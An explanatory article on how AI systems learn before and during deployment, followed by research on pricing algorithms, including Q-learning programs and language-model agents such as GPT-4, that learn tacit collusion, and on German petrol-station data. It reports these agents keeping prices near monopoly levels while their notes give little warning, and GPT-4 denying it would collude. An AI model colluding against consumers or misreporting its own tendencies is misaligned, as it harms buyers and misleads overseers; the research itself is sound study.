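# How deployed AI systems improve: training before release and learning while in use

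## Learning before release and learning in use: what changes and where it is stored

An AI system can get better at its task in two ways. Its developer can adjust it before release, using large collections of data and a great deal of computation, and then put the finished version into service. Or the system can go on changing after release, through the clicks, sales, corrections and conversations it meets in use. The familiar chatbots rely almost entirely on the first way. Recommendation feeds rely heavily on the second, and researchers are trying to extend it to language models, the systems that produce text. (Self-improvement can also mean AI systems that do AI research and so help to build their successors. That is a separate subject.)

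A system that stays fixed after release goes out of date, and it repeats a mistake however often users correct it. A system that keeps learning in use can keep up with changes in the world, but anyone who controls its inputs can also steer it, and the system running in June is no longer the one that was tested in January.

### Weights, gradient steps and fine-tuning

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to the next layer. Every connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one influences the other. The weights, also called parameters, determine the network's output for a given input. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

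The adjustment proceeds in small steps. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which tells for each weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the whole list of weights, L for the loss and η for the step size (the learning rate), the rule is

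θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

and a training run repeats it an enormous number of times, usually on a batch of examples at once.

A language model's first and most expensive training stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in text from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by a large international panel of experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but has not been specifically trained to be useful.

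Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on narrower data or feedback. In its simplest form, developers supply examples of what they want. A general-purpose model might be trained on a large set of radiological images, for example. Good examples take a lot of work to write, and people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments instead. People compare pairs of outputs, the developer trains a second network to predict their preferences, and the language model learns by trial and error with that network's score as its reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used this method to turn GPT-3, which merely continued text, into a model that followed instructions. Where a program can check the answer,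 as in mathematics or coding, developers can use the result of that check as the reward instead of human judgments.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Numbers pass through the model's layers, and in most current systems this leaves the weights unchanged. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic explainer from Transformer, points out that praising a good answer in a chat session has no effect on the weights.

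### The release cycle

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model as a sequence of training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. After some months, while users are still talking to that version, the developer collects feedback and trains, tests and releases a new one. The testing depends on the freeze, because a model that changes afterward is no longer the one the testers examined.

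Today's chatbots learn from their users, but slowly and indirectly. In an early example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that people had typed into earlier versions of the model. People chose which prompts to include, others judged the answers, and OpenAI could examine the result before anyone outside the company saw it.

Developers who build products on a model care that its weights stay frozen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model identifier never change, and that an updated version gets a new identifier. It warns, however, that the surrounding systems (the software that routes requests, the safety filters and the procedure that picks each word) can change, and that this sometimes causes small differences in behaviour.

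The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A model can stay unchanged for a year even if someone alters the system that contains it every week.

### Four places to keep a change

A change made after release lasts only if it is stored. The main places to store it are the model's input text, a set of notes outside the model, a small set of added weights, and the main weights.

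| Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the conversation or task ends | One conversation, unless an operator puts the same text into all of them | Remove the text or start afresh |
| External memory | Until someone deletes or overwrites the entry | Whoever shares the store: one user, a team or every customer | Delete or correct the entry |
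| Adapter (add-on weights) | Until the operator removes or retrains it | Every request that runs through the adapter | Unload it, if it is still separate |
| Main weights | Until further training or a rollback | Every user of that version | Restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of earlier weights |

The context window is the text that a model can take in at once: the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers, any documents, and the operator's instructions. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from this text alone. A model given three addresses in an unusual format will probably put the fourth in the same format, with no change to its weights. Transformer traces the first demonstration to GPT-3 in 2020, and several companies have since extended their windows to one or two million tokens (words or fragments of words). According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for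 AI Agents* (2026), however, performance can fall sharply as the text grows, even well inside the supported length, and summarising old material to make room permanently loses detail.

A change in context usually affects only one conversation, but it can affect many. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes a block of instructions that opens every conversation in the Claude apps and that the company revises from time to time. Each revision can change how the product behaves for app users all at once, without changing the model's weights. Customers who use the models through the programming interface don't get these revisions.

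External memory lasts longer. It may be a database, a file of notes or a library of small programs. Software searches it and copies whatever looks relevant into the context window, a technique commonly called retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name generally works this way. Each entry is a separate record, so an operator can read, correct or delete it without affecting the rest. The problems are mostly with the search. An old entry can rank so low that the software never retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. Stale or contradictory entries also accumulate and can make answers worse than having no memory would.

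An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original ones alone. The best-known kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose W is one of the network's tables of weights. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. The reduction grows with the size of the table. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number that needed training by a factor of 10,000.

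Because the correction is separate, an operator can keep one base model and plug in a different adapter for each customer or task, which *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) lists among the method's advantages. The operator can also merge the adapter into the original weights, an option that *DAgent* (2025), a paper on automated data analysis, mentions in passing. A plug-in can be removed at once, but to undo a merge the operator needs a copy of the old weights, or a copy of the adapter to subtract. Adapters are also limited in how much they can change a model. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for amending recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

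Changes to the main weights reach everyone who uses that version of the model, and they are the hardest to undo selectively. What the model learns from one conversation is spread across a great many numbers that also serve other purposes, so it is far harder to trace or delete than a database record. An operator can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove something harmful from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes. Restoring an earlier checkpoint works, but it discards everything else the model has learnt since. New training can also wipe out older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. However, knowledge in the weights needs no searching and takes up no context, and it may carry over to cases unlike the one it was learnt from.

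People disagree about whether the lighter methods count as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights and compares a chatbot with a memory store to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes judging a memory by whether it improves later actions, wherever it is stored. The second test seems more useful to anyone affected by the system's behaviour, and there is some evidence that text alone can improve later actions.

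Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, froze a small model with 4 billion parameters and let a second model rewrite its instructions after each batch of problems. The task was to turn questions into database queries. Average accuracy on five databases rose from 57.2% with the original instructions to 67.3%. The set-up was favourable because the rewriting model had been trained specially for the job and was given the correct answers to each batch, which a system in ordinary use seldom has.

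Lessons stored as text can also be lost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight updating methods on the same sequence of unrelated tasks (using software tools, then financial questions, then biology), all with one 8-billion-parameter model. One method, which rewrote only the prompt, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. The only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks changed the weights, with a penalty that kept the model close to its previous version. On facts that had changed since the model's training, reinforcement learning did best, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. Results from one small model are weak evidence for a general ranking, but they do suggest that freezing the weights is not enough to protect what a system already does well.

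### Why longer reasoning is not learning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have found that using more computation at this stage improves the answers, especially in mathematics and programming. This can look like learning, because a model may try one approach to a proof, find a mistake, try another and reach a result it could not have produced in a single pass.

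In a new conversation the next day, though, the same model starts from the same weights and an empty context, so if the same problem comes up, it has to find the mistake again. Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement within an episode, where a model uses extra computation on one problem, from improvement between episodes, where something from finished problems helps with new ones. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the two intra-test-time and inter-test-time evolution. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classes in-context learning within a task as intra-test-time, since the adaptation is immediate and does not change the model.

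Whether the system has learnt something depends on whether anything persists. If the software saves a note about the failed approach and a later task reads it, the system has learnt something, even with frozen weights. If the developer feeds the successful transcript into the next training run, the next version has learnt something. Changes to the weights don't always persist. One of the eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adjusts some weights for each input and resets them before the next. This is a form of test-time training, a family of techniques that "blur the distinction between pretraining and inference" (*Memory for Large Language Models*, 2026).

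### From yearly releases to every click

How often a system changes is separate from where the change is stored. A developer might train a new base model once a year and release fine-tuned versions in between. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, updates its models several times a day. Online learning is faster still, with the system updating as each new observation or small batch arrives. Notes in an external memory can change just as quickly, after every conversation or even during it. More frequent updates leave less time for checking. A company with a month between versions can run a long series of tests and have people read the outputs, while a company that updates on every click has to rely on an automatic check or do without one.

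A model with a single weight is enough to show what speed buys and what it costs. Suppose a program places advertisements and keeps an estimate, w, of how often people click on a particular one. After each showing it records x = 1 for a click and x = 0 for none, and applies the rule

w ← w + 0.01(x − w)

This is a gradient step, as defined above, on half the squared error, ½(x − w)², with a learning rate of 0.01. The slope of this loss with respect to w is −(x − w).

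Suppose the estimate w starts at 10%, which is correct, and the true click rate then rises to 20%. On average, each observation closes one hundredth of the remaining gap, so after n observations the expected gap is 10 points times 0.99ⁿ. After 100 observations, the expected gap is 3.7 points, so the expected estimate is about 16%. Clicks are random, so any single run may land two or three points above or below that. A frozen estimate would stay at 10% until the next release.

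Now suppose the true rate stays at 10% and somebody sends 100 fake clicks. Every x is 1, the gap to close is 90 points instead of 10, and the same rule raises the estimate to 1 − 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. The program can't distinguish a customer's click from a script's because it receives both as the number 1. Once the fake clicks stop, it takes about 400 genuine observations to bring the estimate back within a point of the true rate. If someone notices the problem, an operator with a checkpoint can restore w to 10% immediately.

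Changing the learning rate cannot make the estimate both resistant to fake clicks and quick to follow real changes. At 0.001, the 100 fake clicks raise the estimate to only 19%, but 100 genuine observations of the new 20% rate raise it to only 11%. At 0.1, the estimate catches up almost completely with the real change, but ten fake clicks are enough to push it from 10% to nearly 70%, and it fluctuates by about nine points even without interference. Protection has to come from outside the rule, such as a filter on incoming clicks, a cap on how far w may move in an hour, or a person who reviews the new value before it goes live.

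### The engineers who do the learning

People still do most of the work of learning for large AI models. Engineers choose the data, order the training stages, design the losses and rewards, watch the scores and decide when to start again. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) makes the strong claim that a model learns "essentially nothing" once deployed. Any later adaptation is up to users, who can write better prompts or pay for fine-tuning.

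Dupoux and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of training data, however large, can't fully match the world in which a system has to operate, because real life keeps producing cases that no collection contains and because it changes over time. Fine-tuning for a particular application can help, but it again takes experts and isn't guaranteed to work. A toddler can learn about a new toy without any of this. She can poke at it, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions or think about it, and she switches between these modes by herself. Dupoux and colleagues say current AI lacks three abilities: choosing its own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well it is doing.

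Their remedy, which they present as a blueprint, has one component that learns by observing (System A), another that learns by acting (System B), and a controller (System M) that decides which data go where and when learning happens. To get a good controller, they would imitate evolution by running a simulated learner through a whole lifetime, scoring the result and adjusting the starting design. Each lifetime would count as a single data point, and the procedure would need millions. They think fully autonomous learning of broad scope is probably decades away.

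"Essentially nothing" fairly describes the weights of a typical chatbot, but it fits some other systems less well. Social media feeds already adapt to their users in real time, which Transformer counts as a partial example of continual learning, and by 2026 researchers had a range of methods for adapting language models during use. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge the language-model methods but call them minor variations on a rigid system compared with a child acquiring an entire language, which is arguably a high bar. Still, a weaker version of their claim holds even for systems that update themselves, because people decide how those systems learn. In the click-rate example, the program adjusts w without help, but a person decided that a click counts as success, set the step at 0.01 and chose w as the value to adjust. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago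 and the author of a textbook on continual learning, similarly told Transformer that every current approach depends on people giving the model neatly packaged data. In October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still described agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, as unable to improve reliably from experience over long periods of use.

Dupoux and colleagues also warn that the more freedom a system has in how it explores and learns, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it keeps to the objectives its designers intended. They suggest that people should be able to audit the controller and step in to constrain it.

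## Simulated pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program learns by trying a price, recording the profit and adjusting, so nobody has to label data or write model answers. Learning is harder when a competitor runs a similar program, because each program keeps changing the market that the other is learning about. The two might undercut each other until prices are low, or they might settle on high prices, although nobody at either firm planned it. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without an agreement or any communication.

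Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices high. They had pairs of programs compete in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of rounds, with no instruction to cooperate or way to exchange messages. They then gave the trained programs new competitors, which makes the study an unusually direct comparison of learning before release with learning in use.

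### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program stores everything it learns in a table, so it needs no neural network. The table has a row for every situation the program can be in (the state, s) and a column for every action it can take (a). The number in each cell, Q(s, a), is an estimate of how much profit will follow if the program takes that action now and the actions with the highest estimates afterwards. Later profit counts for less. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, one unit of profit in the next period is worth 0.95 now.

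After each period the program changes a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the state that follows, and α is the learning rate. The maximum is taken over all actions a′ in the row for s′. The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of the action's value, and the rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards it, much as the click-rate estimate moved towards each new observation.

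Suppose a cell holds 5.0, the profit is 0.30, the best value in the next row is 5.2, the discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.15. The new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24. The cell becomes 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036, and every other cell stays the same. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one cell, and only slightly, so the algorithm has to visit each cell many times. This takes longer with a bigger table.

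A program that always chose the price with the highest estimated value would never test the others, so it also has to experiment. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a program picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t, and otherwise takes the price with the highest value in the current row. In the setting they analysed most closely, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance of a random price starts at 100% and falls to about 14% after 500,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

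### Two firms and fifteen prices

The basic market has two identical firms. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the products differ slightly, so a firm that undercuts the other wins many of its customers but not all. The competitive price is about 1.47. If the firms competed only once, this price would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, about 1.92.

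Each firm earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so both would prefer the monopoly price. But that price is hard to sustain because when one firm charges the monopoly price of 1.92, the other can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 0.41 in that period, leaving its competitor with 0.20.

The programs start without any of this information. Each chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. The state consists only of the two prices from the previous period. Each program's table therefore has 225 rows (15 × 15), one for each state, and 15 columns, one for each price, for a total of 3,375 cells. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once neither program's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods. Nearly all the sessions met this criterion.

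They measured the outcome with what they call the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In this formula, π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. A value of 0 means that firms earn the competitive profit, and 1 means that they earn the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the closely analysed setting it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per period. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

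### Why neither program cuts its price

High prices could mean that the programs had learnt badly and never found the profitable price cut. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both continue setting prices from their tables.

When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the other program's next price was about 1.54, or 13% lower, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable. The firm that undercut gained for one period, but its discounted profit was 3 to 4% lower than if it had not cut its price.

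Economists call this punishment, although it requires no intention. The price with the highest value is 1.78 in the row for "both firms charged 1.78" and a low price in the row for "the competitor charged much less". Those low prices lead to another row, where the highest-valued price is usually a bit higher, and this repeats until prices have climbed back up. During the long period of experiments, each program undercut the other many times, and the poor profits that followed lowered the values in the cells for undercutting.

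The response to smaller forced cuts was more telling, because both programs then dropped their prices further than the original cut. That would be odd if they were merely drifting back to their usual prices. Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that punishment needs. A program with no memory of past prices cannot respond to an undercut, and most of the profit gain disappeared when memory was removed. With a discount factor of 0.35, which makes future losses hardly count, the gain fell to 16%.

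### New competitors for trained programs

At the midpoint of the parameter range, learning took 850,000 periods on average. A computer can simulate that many periods in a few seconds, but a shop that changed its price every ten minutes would need 16 years. A firm would therefore presumably train its program in a simulator first, just as AlphaGo's developers had the Go-playing program play against itself for several weeks before it faced professionals.

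To see whether this would work for pricing, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and matched each program with a new partner. They switched off random exploration but let the tables keep updating after every period.

With new partners, the programs' average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. At first they kept choosing prices that had worked with their old partners. The low profits then reduced the values stored for those prices, the programs switched to other prices, and the profit gain rose quickly. The programs settled again in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. Their profit gain ended somewhat below its old level, but returned to that level when the experimenters turned exploration on again.

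Skill at Go transfers to new opponents because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to coordinate and a strong move is strong against almost anyone. In the pricing simulations, whether 1.78 is a good price depends on how the other program will respond, which differs from pair to pair. Some pairs settled on a common price, which ranged from about 1.62 to 1.97. Others settled on two different prices or repeated a short cycle of prices. The severity of the punishments also varied, with no clear pattern.

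Suppose that program A, which settled at 1.78 with its old partner, now competes with program B, which settled at 1.85 with another. Each opens with its usual price. In B's table, a competitor's price of 1.78 counts as an undercut, so B drops to about 1.57. This puts A in a row of its own table that it seldom visited with its old partner, and the values there reflect how that partner used to respond. Both tables are accurate about costs and customers but wrong about how the other program responds.

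So most of what the programs gained from training was knowledge of one particular competitor, and they had to learn the new one in use. The quick recovery is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a pricing program in advance, but it partly reflects the set-up. The original learning could not finish until random exploration had nearly died out, while the rematched pairs did not have to wait for this. The new partners also had the same design and came from the same simulated market, which made transfer about as easy as it can be. A tenth of 850,000 periods is still more than a year and a half at one price change every ten minutes.

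### Objections and replies

Calvano and colleagues regard the time scale as an open issue. They point out that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that more efficient algorithms can update many neighbouring cells at once. They also mention financial markets, where millions of trades can take place within days, though their model would need changes to fit these markets.

Others doubt that training in advance can help at all. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) argue that programs overfit to the competitors they meet in training, learning those competitors' quirks instead of something general. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, a 2026 study of pricing algorithms, summarises their result as showing that collusion breaks down when the learnt policies move from the training environment to the market. Collusion also broke down in the rematching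 test, but programs that keep learning can recover, so the criticism applies most strongly to a firm that freezes its program at release.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) question whether Q-learning is prone to collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that their close analysis of how it works gave no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily. The article also reports work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude, which would mean that some high prices come from programs that stopped searching too soon. Calvano and colleagues' figures don't fit this explanation very well. In about half of the sessions in their main setting, each program had found a best response to the other, and the profit gain in those sessions was 85%, the same as in the rest. However, the programs' exploration always faded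 out, so the study did not test programs that keep experimenting.

A competitor with a smarter program might also take advantage of a simple one. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, list this risk, along with slow and costly training, among the main barriers to the adoption of such algorithms. Calvano and colleagues had calculated how much more any opponent could earn against a finished table, which no longer changes, than the partner that had learnt alongside it. The gain was usually less than 0.5%, and at no setting more than 1.2%. They leave open whether somebody could exploit a program while it is still learning, for example by choosing prices to shape its table, as the fake clicks shaped the estimate of the click rate.

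Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, reproduced the original result after translating the code from Fortran into Python, again finding profit gains of 70 to 90%, with price wars after a deviation. This makes a programming error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether firms would use such an algorithm or whether real markets resemble the simulated one.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* examines bandit algorithms, which keep a running record of how much each price has earned and usually ignore what competitors charged. They learn faster than Q-learning and cope better with large numbers of products. The article proves that prices end up at or near the competitive level in two standard market models when sellers use one important class of these algorithms, those that almost never pick a price whose average profit is clearly worse than another's.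 In the simulations, most other bandit algorithms also led to prices at or near that level.

The exception was an algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB, which favours prices that it has seldom tried and makes no random choices. Two identical copies can therefore end up trying the same prices at the same time. Each then compares the profit when both charge high prices with the profit when both charge low ones, and the high price comes out ahead. Prices fell quickly to the competitive level when the sellers used different algorithms, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. The article concludes that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion and says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites some evidence of use, including a report by researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba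 on a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning.

Whether the UCB result counts as collusion depends on the definition. Some economists include any persistently high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design. Others require a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues' programs have such a scheme, but bandit algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a market where one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and the other learns the most profitable response. Both earn well, but Hartline argues that this is not collusion, because only the seller with the fixed distribution is behaving uncompetitively.

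### Programs and people in the same market

People also collude tacitly, so high prices among programs are more worrying if people in the same position would have charged less. Werner compared programs with people in a simplified market. Sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller if its price is 4 or less. The Q-learning programs first trained against each other, and their tables stayed fixed when they competed against people.

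In markets with two sellers, prices were higher when both were programs than when either was a person. A program and a person charged about as much as two people did. With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one. Prices could rise above those in all-human markets once most of the sellers were programs, especially if the people were inexperienced.

Werner assigned the programs to the firms, whereas real managers decide whether to use one. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, gave 300 participants the same two-seller market, in three groups of 100. The first group set its own prices. The second could hand over all pricing to a trained program at the start of each game, and the third could get recommendations from the program and override them. Everybody played five games, each with a 95% chance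 of continuing after every round.

The program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round. Otherwise it charges 1. When both sellers charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A person who undercuts the program by charging 3 earns 180 in that round but only 30 in the next if both then charge 1. That totals 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4, so undercutting earns less when the game is likely to continue.

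Between 45% and 86% of participants still used the program, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it. Use fell as they gained experience. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could hand over pricing completely, but by the last game they were significantly higher in the group with no program than in either of the others. Normann and colleagues attribute the change to repeated overrides and to participants undercutting the program's prices, which discouraged others from using it.

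The program had learnt to collude with copies of itself, and it could not adapt to people who behaved differently. Normann and colleagues had stopped it from learning further because Q-learning is too slow to learn much during a real market interaction. Their result is weak evidence about systems that adapt much faster, such as language models.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues put language models into Calvano and colleagues' market. Their main experiment, from late 2023 and early 2024, used GPT-4 for both firms. The model's weights never changed, and the researchers kept their queries from being used to train later models. In each of 300 periods, the software sent the model both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit for the previous 100 periods. It also sent two short files, one of plans and one of insights, which the model had written in the previous period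 and could now rewrite. The model therefore adapted only through changes in its input.

The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and another added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level in both cases. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first version. With the second, average profit over the last 50 periods was about 55% of the way from competition to monopoly on Calvano and colleagues' scale. Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach its results, while the language models needed at most a few hundred, presumably because training before release had already taught them a good deal about markets.

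The notes affected the prices. Fish and colleagues went back to early points in finished runs, replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased the insights and let the model set its price again. Its prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by almost the same amount. In a separate test with a single seller, the model found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 out of 12 when the researchers wiped both files after every period. Keeping just one of the files worked almost as well as keeping both.

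There is less evidence of punishment than in the Q-learning study. When the competitor's price fell by 0.10, the model's next price was on average only about 0.01 lower under the instructions that produced the highest prices, and the effect was even smaller under the other instructions. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with reward and punishment because the response lasts for several periods, but it is much smaller than the 13% cuts made by the Q-learning programs.

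Newer models also keep prices high, though perhaps less so. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. The average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Lowering the discount factor removes most of the collusion in Q-learning, but telling a language model to prefer earlier profit does not reliably do the same. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, average prices hardly moved (1.685 against 1.689), and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports instead that patient agents charged high prices and short-sighted ones priced competitively. Its agents received a specific discount factor, which may explain the difference.

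The same study varied the number of patient sellers. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When language models competed against Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level. But these runs lasted 1,000 periods, and a Q-learning program that starts from scratch has hardly begun to learn by then.

Competitors may well buy their software from different suppliers, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) combined language models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Each model was its maker's cheapest, had reasoning set to the minimum, and received data from the last 20 periods along with its own short notes. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT markets gained nothing because GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly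 level, where too many customers stop buying. The instructions and the market were the same throughout, so these differences come from the models, and hence from what their makers did before release.

Mixing the models did not generally make markets more competitive. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Within mixed markets, the models that pushed prices up earned less than those that followed. Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled highest, while its competitors charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Fish and colleagues similarly found that when they gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, the one that charged less earned more.

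An operator can read all the notes these models produce, but they give little warning. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans from the main experiment mentioned a price war. Asking the model directly is no better. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion with others, and the reply was no.

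## Pricing software in real markets

Shops, hotels, landlords and petrol stations already use software to set prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a Stanford Law School paper, such software is most useful where the cost of serving each customer varies but a company can estimate it from data, as in insurance, and where demand changes quickly, as with taxis, flights and hotel rooms. Companies seldom disclose which software they use, and vendors publish little about how it works, so it is hard to find out whether any of this software has learnt to keep prices high, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did in simulation.

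The best evidence comes from German petrol stations. Since August 2013 they have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which shares the prices with apps and navigation systems to help drivers find cheap petrol. A station's software can also use the data to track competitors' prices, and economists can use it to reconstruct what each station charged. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs prices for the period when AI pricing software came into wide use, and was the first published study of the software's effect on competition in a whole market.

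### Finding the stations that used the software

Trade publications reported that the software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but nobody outside the industry had a list of buyers. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors' changes, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, summarised its method and results after the journal accepted it.

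For each station and measure, a statistical test compares behaviour before and after every possible break week. The F-statistic measures how much better the data fit a model with a change in that week than a model with no change. The week with the highest F-statistic is the best candidate for a break. For example, if a station changed its price about four times a day until the end of June and nine times a day from July, the F-statistic would peak around the start of July.

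A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager or a new competitor nearby. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if the most likely break dates on at least two of the four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving. The test presumably still misses some adopters and includes some stations that changed their behavior without adopting the software.

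Stations chose whether to buy the pricing software, so comparing adopters' profits with other stations' would not isolate its effect. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also run the station better in other ways. Economists address this with an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other effect on the outcome. Here the instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. Brands have helped their stations pay for new technology before, including electronic payment, so a station whose brand supports the software can get it more cheaply, whatever its local circumstances. The estimate uses only the part of adoption that the brand's behaviour predicts.

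This fails if a brand that promotes the software also changes its pricing policy nationwide, because the policy change could itself raise margins. An earlier version of the study, a January 2021 working paper, partly addresses this concern. It used the availability and quality of local broadband as a second set of instruments, since most of the software runs in the cloud, and the estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

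### Higher margins when every competitor adopts

A station's margin is the difference between the retail price and the wholesale price. Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, though margins rose only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

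The estimates changed somewhat between versions. The 2021 working paper put the average effect at 9% and the effect in two-station markets at 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. MSI's summary of a 2024 talk by Ershov puts the effect of adoption by all stations in a small market at 30%. In all of them, the effect depends on competitors.

That pattern is the main reason to think the software weakened competition. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations that adopted before their only competitor did. In the working paper, the highest prices at adopting stations without competitors fell.

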